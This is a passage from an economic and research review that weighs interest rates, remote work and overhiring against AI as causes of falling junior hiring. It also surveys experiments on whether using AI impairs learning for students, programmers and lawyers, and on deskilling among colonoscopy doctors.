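*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, makes the most developed case against AI as the cause. Almost half of the decline that the Canaries paper documented for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet think such a fast response is implausible, because firms would have had to decide that AI could replace juniors, secure their data and redesign their work in that time. OpenAI released the programming interface for building on ChatGPT only in March 2023, and a version with business-grade security only in August.

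The timing of job ads suggests a cause that predates ChatGPT. Ads in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest-rate rises in four decades. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these sectors are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Ads for exposed occupations also fell more than other ads in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

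They then explain why a general hiring freeze would look as if employers were singling out young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, its employers have no preference for experience, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25%. The older groups stay the same size because as many people age into them as age out.

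Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied in February that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. In their later revision, controlling for this sensitivity left the 18-point gap unchanged. But their sensitivity measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to software firms and consultancies in 2022. A better reply is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

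They conceded that, with controls for changes that affect a whole firm, the gap became significant only in 2024, so other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. AI is a more plausible cause from 2024, when companies had better models and secure products, but it could then account for less of the decline. The 2024 date also depends on the within-firm estimates that proved sensitive in the August revision.

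*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) is one of the few papers to estimate how much interest rates contributed to the decline. Lee Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, compared industries within each state using government records that link employers to their workers. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that surprise changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline in employment, but found no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring. Hiring began to fall immediately after the release, which agrees with Hosseini and Lichtinger's dating but not with the February note's.

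The ageing argument explains why a hiring freeze affects young workers most, but the freeze would also have to be deeper in exposed occupations to produce the gap. Iscenko and Curto Millet think interest rates made it deeper there, and much of their case depends on that claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that hiring of young people in exposed jobs fell below the level needed to replace those who age out or leave, and that 18- to 21-year-olds show a similar pattern.

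Iscenko and Curto Millet also report that junior and senior ads in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since 2022. If AI were replacing juniors in particular, junior ads should have fallen more. But they rely on labels from Lightcast, which infers the experience a job requires from the ad's title and description, so some ads may be in the wrong group. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI posted fewer ads overall, but their data on ads don't show seniority. A general hiring slowdown at these firms could have hurt juniors most, because junior jobs need refilling more often.

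### Overhiring and remote work

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which may explain much of what happened to young software developers but doesn't account for receptionists or customer service workers. These companies are also among the keenest users of AI, but excluding them makes the young workers' gap in the ADP data only slightly smaller, and excluding computer occupations leaves it almost unchanged. These results also count against another possible explanation, a 2022 change in American tax law that stopped firms from deducting the cost of software development immediately. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the fall in junior hiring was spread across industries.

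Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Juniors who work from home get less help from colleagues and cost more to supervise, so remote firms may prefer experienced workers. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job ads, found that the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work.

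Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because the studies used different data or because one defined juniors by age and the other by job level. Brynjolfsson's team also found that, among jobs that can't be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in those fairly exposed to AI, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, than in less exposed ones. Remote work does not readily explain this gap.

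The two causes may also work together. Firms that moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, possibly because they had already put their work into documents and messages. If the causes do work together, dividing the decline between the two may not be very meaningful.

### Exposure scores and the Danish records

A review by Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Measures of how exposed occupations are to AI differ from each other and from data on actual use. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how much firms overhired, how easily people can work remotely and how much they depend on immigrants, and any of these might explain a difference in hiring. The review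 also cautions against taking executives' explanations at face value, because a chief executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to overhiring.

Whether lawyers count as highly exposed to AI depends on the score used. PwC's version of the score by Felten and co-authors puts them among the most exposed occupations, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using the score from Eloundou's group, list them among the remote-friendly jobs with relatively low exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, and in each case young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on one score, but a claim about a single profession might.

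Instead of relying on scores, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether they used AI and linked the answers to official records of their jobs and pay. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the study found no effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. Workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as before. Employment of young Danes declined in some occupations, but the researchers' comparisons showed that AI was not the cause. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that AI did change how Danish workers spent their time. Later Danish data, from a period when nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, again showed no measurable effect on earnings.

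Data on earnings and hours cover only people who have jobs, so they are weak evidence about graduates who weren't hired. The workplace finding is stronger evidence against the AI explanation, because a firm that replaced beginners with AI should have created fewer jobs. However, the study's first results covered an early period, and in the February note from Stanford the clearest American effects appear from 2024 onward.

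By contrast, a Swedish study by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues, as described by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. The Swedish study compared occupations by exposure, while Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces that had adopted AI with those that hadn't. The two results could both be right if employers hold back on hiring before they adopt AI, or if something other than AI caused the relative decline in exposed occupations. The Danish method would also miss an effect that spread to all employers at once.

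### National data for 2026

Official surveys of American households show a weaker version of the pattern in payroll data. *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of jobs and unemployment. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Layoffs did not rise, but fewer people entering the labour market found a job in these occupations straight away. Even if every missing job had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

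A March 2026 study by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reached a similar conclusion, according to State of AI, a website that summarises research. The study found no rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations, but the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in those occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release. There was no such change for people over 25. The 14% drop amounts to about half a percentage point, because only a small share of young people start such a job in any month.

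The unemployment rate of recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, which SIEPR says was 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested whether AI was responsible by looking at June, July and August 2026, because they thought this might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by almost two points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

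These results conflict with the payroll data less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café is employed, so she does not add to the unemployment rate. Atkinson and Yamco point out that the survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. A computer science graduate who never finds a programming job will never appear as an unemployed programmer. Unemployment can therefore stay flat while fewer people start careers in exposed professions. Still, the results suggest that forecasts of mass graduate unemployment have not come true so far.

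The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes graduates' difficulties largely to low hiring overall, and notes that only about one in ten college-educated workers has a job in a high-tech industry. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, by St. Louis Fed economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, compares several possible causes, including weaker demand for labour, fewer factory jobs and growing demand for workers with AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, they estimate that demand for AI skills accounts for about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds.

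That estimate concerns employers asking for AI skills, which is closer to raising the standard for beginners than to replacing them. But demand for AI skills grew over the same years as youth unemployment, and anything else that rose steadily in that period could produce a similar association.

Not every study finds harm to workers in industries exposed to AI. *The Bottom Rung*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares each local industry with the same industry in other states, where a different mix of jobs makes it more or less exposed. The more exposed industries did better. Tucker also compared industries and states but looked only at people in their early twenties. Both results could hold if firms in exposed industries grew while hiring fewer beginners.

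### Evidence that would separate the causes

Most studies so far show a correlation between AI exposure and young workers' prospects. Several different causes would produce that correlation, and they imply different outcomes in cases that researchers have only begun to examine.

| Situation | If AI is the main cause | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates stay well below their peak for several years | junior hiring in exposed jobs stays low | it recovers along with other hiring (interest rates) |
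| Firms bring staff back to the office | junior hiring stays low | it recovers at those firms (remote work) |
| AI becomes reliable at a task it used to fail at | junior hiring falls in jobs built around that task | hiring does not change at that point |
| Two similar firms differ only in how much they use AI | the heavier user hires fewer juniors | both hire about the same number |

The last comparison would be the most informative, but it is hard to make. ADP removes firms' names from its records, so researchers can't match the records to firms' spending on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states by how much people there use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest. The states with the heaviest use probably also have more technology firms and more remote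 work, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of those differences.

The payments company Ramp has data on what its customers spend on AI. SIEPR reports that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, mostly at the heaviest spenders. Hosseini and Lichtinger found fewer juniors at adopting firms, but both findings can be true because a firm can grow overall while hiring fewer beginners. Fast-growing firms may also be more likely to buy AI, so the purchase may not have caused the growth.

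A staged introduction like the one in the call centre would help show whether AI is reducing the hiring of beginners. If a large employer gave AI agents to randomly chosen offices a year before the others, economists could compare how many beginners each office hired, provided that managers made hiring decisions locally and didn't cut hiring in advance. The productivity experiments have mostly followed people who already had jobs, so researchers would need to track vacancies too to measure the effect on hiring.

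## Do beginners learn less when AI does part of the work?

A junior's memo can look equally good whether she has learned to write one or an AI tool did the part she couldn't do. To find out whether she learned less, someone has to test her without the tool and compare her results with those of people who learned without it.

Researchers have run a few dozen experiments of this kind, and the results depend heavily on how people use AI. Beginners who get finished answers from it tend to do better work but learn less, while those who get explanations or examples have often learned more than beginners working alone. Nearly all the evidence comes from students, and most studies lasted between an hour and a few weeks.

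### Testing people with the tool and without it

Researchers usually assign people at random to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Scores during practice show how AI affects the work, and scores on the test show how it affects learning. Some researchers repeat the test days later to measure how much people have forgotten.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) uses a version of the same method for office work. Adults worked out the cause of a problem and explained it in an email, some of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then answered paid questions without the assistant. In one question, their boss had not read the email yet and wanted to know the root cause, which tested whether they understood the explanation they had sent.

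Results are hard to interpret when people aren't randomly assigned to use AI. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. Those who used the help did better with it than they did afterwards without it. In the last phase they got 3.42 items right per minute, against 3.86 for people who had never asked for help. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. The researchers tried to allow for this by estimating each person's starting ability.

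University students score much higher on assignments for which AI is available than on supervised exams without it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't show how much AI contributed.

### School mathematics with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise maths in one of three ways. Some used a chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, others used a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and a control group practised without AI. The trial ran in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions spread across about fifty ordinary classes, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

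Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. The researchers think pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch.

The 17% fall is relative to the control group's average, which was low. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the gap to 0.19 standard deviations. That is about five marks out of 100, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 42nd percentile.

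The tutor version avoided the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show it improved learning. The tutor more than doubled pupils' performance in practice sessions, but KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports that their exam scores were matched by pupils who had practised without AI.

The participants were teenagers, and the findings may not carry over to junior professionals, who could be either more or less likely to let AI do the thinking. The only reason for a pupil to solve a practice problem is to learn. A trainee accountant has to produce a correct reconciliation for a client, so she may have good reason to take the AI's answer and move on. But her career depends on understanding accounting, and she already knows more about it than a 15-year-old knows about algebra.

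### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people much closer to the workplace: 52 professional and freelance programmers who used Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer, and only four for less than four years. They were beginners only at Trio, much like an engineer who joins a new team and has to learn its tools.

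Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, which were to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and to retrieve records and deal with any that were missing. All had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

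The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen belonged to a research programme it ran. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

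Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to find out how people had used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
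| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, and the other 12 about 33%. But the groups are small, and people sorted themselves into them. A programmer who asks how Trio works is probably more curious about it, and might have learned more with any tool. The people who asked good questions scored about the same as those without AI, so they seem to have learned little from the assistant that they couldn't have learned from the instructions.

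The set-up may have exaggerated the harm. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150, so they had little reason to learn the library. The quiz also came straight afterwards, so it's unclear whether the gap would have lasted. But junior staff with deadlines face similar pressure to finish quickly.

In the pilot studies, it was hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. On the first recruitment platform, about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and many still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin switched platforms and checked compliance with screen recordings. A study without such checks would understate the difference between the groups.

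### Practice that went better with AI

In other experiments, people who practised with AI did better on later tasks without it. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as keeping text short and making it easy to reply to. Some participants then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some rewrote it alone, and some did not practise. Afterwards, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

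People who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much during practice as those who practised alone, but wrote better letters in the test. The average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later. By then, people who had practised alone did no better than those who had not practised at all.

In a second experiment, some participants used the AI and others worked from personal comments by professional editors. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience, but the participants who had used the AI wrote slightly better letters in the test. In a third experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as those who practised with the tool, so people seem to have learned from the AI's examples.

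However, the measure of quality favours the tool, because raters scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI applied. The differences were smaller when other people picked which applicant they would rather interview. They chose letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, against 50% for letters by people who had practised alone, and they found no difference between the AI and the human editors. A good example can also teach most of the skill of rewriting a one-page letter, which is less true of cross-examining a witness or diagnosing a patient.

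Contractor and Reyes tested a plain chatbot on a task closer to studying. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. On a test straight afterwards, students with access to ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. On an unannounced second test a week later, taken without AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this smaller gap was only marginally significant. Both groups had spent the same total time on the task, but the students with ChatGPT spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing.

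The average immediate gain is less certain than it looks, because students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain fell by almost half. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

They also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. About six students had it write their essays, which graders rated far above the control group's. A week later, without AI, the same students' essays were no better than the control group's. Students who had asked for explanations submitted ordinary essays in the first session but were ahead on the test a week later. Six students are too few to prove anything, but Shen and Tamkin's programmers showed the same pattern.

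The average effect across studies is modest. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials, including the Turkish one, in which learners used AI and then took a test without it. AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. They cite an average gain of 0.29 standard deviations from structured human tutoring.

### Trainee doctors, programmers and lawyers

Several of the pooled trials involved people training for a profession. Gains in the table are in standard deviations, and participants took every final test without AI.

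| Learners | Studied with AI | Comparison group | Difference on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 medical interns, China | two weeks of ChatGPT-assisted teaching in children's cardiology | bedside teaching with the same cases | −0.07 (no detectable difference) |
| 110 medical students, China | a week of orthopaedics revision with ChatGPT | ordinary internet resources | +0.40 |
| 187 dental students, China | a week of training videos plus ChatGPT | the videos alone | +0.67 |
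| 70 dental students, Cyprus | an assignment on radiation biology with ChatGPT | a literature search | +0.52 |
| 275 programming students, Germany | a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT or an AI tutor | no AI | −0.01 and −0.07 (no detectable difference) |

The medical and dental students did well, but they used ChatGPT to study, not to do any of a doctor's or dentist's work. Their results are therefore better evidence about AI as a teacher than about AI that does part of the job, such as drafting clinical notes. The interns in both groups scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for their exam to show a difference. In the programming trial, AI helped with the exercise itself. Students with either tool did better on the exercise than those without, but learned no more.

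None of the 14 trials covered law or accountancy. In autumn 2025 four professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, ran a trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. They cast each student as an associate whose supervising partner had sent an email asking for a memo. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's summary, lists the tasks:

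- in up to 75 minutes, work out a legal rule from five sources and write it up, with or without Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- answer six multiple-choice questions in 10 minutes, with no AI and no sources;
- in up to 60 minutes, apply the rule to a new client's situation, without AI;
- revise that second memo in 20 minutes, with AI for everyone.

The subject was restrictions that stay attached to goods after a sale, an area of property law few students would have known. Students who began with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and then wrote better second memos without AI, although the professors had predicted they would struggle once they lost it. These students did no worse on the multiple-choice questions.

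Schwarcz said on the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he thinks the AI helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over to the second memo. His evidence is that the advantage in the second memo disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the first.

An equally good explanation is that students who had used AI were working from better notes, since they could consult their first memo while writing the second. The multiple-choice test, the only one taken without AI or notes, showed no harm from AI. That is still reassuring, because the professors had expected harm. Students with AI were also told to check its output against the sources and ask follow-up questions, which not every associate will do when working late.

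Schwarcz said that a different study design might have produced the harm he expected, and that his biggest worry, the long-term effect on how lawyers learn to learn, remains untested. He is also wary of first-year students using AI before they have the basic skills.

The one directly relevant trial of practising professionals, registered by Autor as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, studied a tool that drafts and criticises patent claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. Participants also received training in using it. Contractor and Reyes report that senior lawyers' unaided work improved afterwards, while junior lawyers' did not. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the tool's version of a claim was better than their own. If so, learning from AI takes some existing expertise, as supervising it does. The finding is bad news for career ladders,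 although the juniors' lack of improvement doesn't mean they lost skill.

### What beginners learn from

Beginners seem to learn most from doing the reasoning themselves. An associate researching whether the client from Virginia can stop paying for broken refrigerated trailers will probably start by thinking that nobody should have to pay for trailers that don't work. She then has to discover why a lease from a finance company is different. If an AI agent gives her the finished memo, she learns the answer to this question but may not learn to distrust her first reaction to the next one. Merely handling the AI's output doesn't help much. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it and scored about the same on the quiz.

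Errors are a second source of learning. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical programmer with it only one. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others were instructive. In Trio, a program has to wait explicitly for certain functions to finish. A programmer who forgets this gets a warning that she never "awaited" a function, and has to find out what that means. The quiz tested such points. Shen and Tamkin think these errors explain why the unaided group did best on finding errors, though they did not vary the number of errors to test this.

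People learn little from an error if the AI fixes it. The four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code were the slowest group and had the lowest scores. Those who asked only about concepts also made many errors, but fixed them on their own.

AI can give beginners better feedback than they usually get at work. A junior may wait days for a partner's comments and receive only a brief note. The cover-letter experiments suggest that people learn from seeing a better version of something they have just attempted, and that practice without one can teach almost nothing. AI can supply that version immediately and as often as the junior wants. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which undergraduate physics students learned more with a carefully designed AI tutor than in classes built around active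 problem-solving.

Beginners also need to practise often enough, and most experiments can't show whether they do because they fix the time people spend. Contractor and Reyes point out that their students had nothing better to do with the time AI saved. Outside a laboratory, people may stop earlier. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years of activity on a commercial maths platform after ChatGPT's release, and finds that students spent less time on problems and built up less knowledge. The study is observational, so it relies on comparing problems that are easier to pass to a chatbot with those that are harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. In a trial by Franco and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, students learning Esperanto with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those without it and did no better on the exam.

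If AI halves the time a trainee needs to reconcile an account, she gets as much practice as before only if her firm gives her twice as many accounts or leaves her time to do some by hand.

On this evidence, an associate keeps most of the learning if she asks AI to explain a term, criticise her own draft or show her a stronger version of it. She loses most of it if she asks for the finished memo, or pastes in a partner's corrections and asks for a fix. A middle course is to let AI write the first version and then question the AI about it until she can defend every line. Only two of Shen and Tamkin's participants did this, but the Minnesota students were told to do something similar, and it worked well for them.

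Rules about how to use AI have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave people the same AI tool and steered some of them towards learning, for example with a tutoring prompt or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, the steered group later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on tests than people who used AI without guidance. In the Turkish trial, this gain only brought pupils back to the level they would have reached without AI. In the Nottingham trial, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores did not rise.

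Making people struggle alone before they get help doesn't reliably improve learning either. In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues tested an AI tutor with university students reading two economics texts. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the texts. Students who first had to read alone for ten minutes scored 0.13 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

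### From the test to the job

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that these trials don't establish lasting skill loss. Nor do they prove that mental engagement makes the difference, since the evidence on engagement comes mostly from observing how people chose to use AI. Shen and Tamkin measured one hour of learning, and say that skills ideally form over months or years. One of the longer trials, in Sierra Leone, used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of the weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils gained 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that well-designed tutoring can help over several weeks. No comparable trial has followed junior staff who use AI for their work.

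The tools have also changed since Shen and Tamkin's study, in which participants typed questions into a chat window and decided what to do with the replies. An AI agent writes, runs and corrects the code without either step. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because even writing a question makes people think about the task. That is a reasonable guess, but a junior who directs agents may also get more practice at breaking down a problem and specifying what she wants, skills their quiz did not cover.

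It is also unclear how much the tested abilities matter at work. A person who can always use an AI writing tool may never need to write a cover letter without it. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this objection in mind. They left out questions on writing code, partly because they expect that skill to matter less, and focused on reading code and finding errors, because somebody has to check what AI produces. Their result is therefore more worrying than a fall in typing speed would be, but they did not test whether programmers with higher scores were better at catching an AI's mistakes. The call-centre workers who stayed faster when their assistant was offline offer some evidence from a real job, but only about speed.

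## Do experienced professionals lose skills when they rely on AI?

Experienced professionals learned their work without AI, so skill loss is a bigger concern for them than missed learning. Few researchers have compared their unaided work before and after they started using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies.

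### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is the usual measure of how well a doctor searches. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

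Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors who had begun to use AI still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these colonoscopies without AI with those the same doctors had done in the three months before the centres introduced it.

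The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After its introduction, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI.

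Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06. So the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are so rare that a small change could easily have gone undetected.

### Other explanations for the drop

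The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for both barely changed the estimate. However, the researchers adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, and they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients.

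Workload changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may be more tired or have less time. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the Polish screening programme suspending colonoscopies from January 2022, which freed capacity that the centres used for patients on their waiting lists. Total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies counted in the study, but the waiting-list patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

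*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a study at a Montreal hospital, provides some evidence against tiredness as the cause. The adenoma detection rate without AI stayed at about 40% throughout a doctor's day, while the rate with AI fell from 50% at the start of the day to 40% later on.

The Polish detection rate was also low on days with AI, at 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rate with or without AI.

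Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly think that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. If that is right, the Polish doctors could still spot adenomas but were not searching as hard, and the decline should be easier to reverse than the loss of an ability.

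Three of the researchers later replied to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), who had written to the journal. The three researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

### Norway and Japan

Two other studies looked for the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the study measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied 53 doctors over three years at a Japanese centre. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked both with and without it.

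| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Doctors | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | on some days, while using AI on others | 19 experienced | fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | after they had stopped using AI | 6 experienced | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (no significant change) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | after they had stopped using AI | 7 less experienced | 31.9% before, 36.3% after (no significant change) |
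| Okumura and colleagues | in some rooms, while using AI in others | 53 of varying ability | did not decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. But the Japanese doctors were also using AI at the time, and their unaided work did not get worse.

The Norwegian study was better designed to detect a lasting loss, but several features could have hidden one. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The 5-millimetre limit would also hide a decline in spotting the smallest growths. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average, and ordinary improvement over that time could have offset a loss. Without adjustment for differences between patients,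 the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower at the end, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The equivalent drop in the Polish study was 30%. The Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

The Japanese doctors who had detected the most adenomas before AI kept improving in the rooms without it, perhaps because they learned from the AI's markings or simply because they did more colonoscopies. The two groups of patients also differed. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of those examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura attributes this gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. He concludes that the studies of skill loss differ too much in length, participants and method to settle the question.

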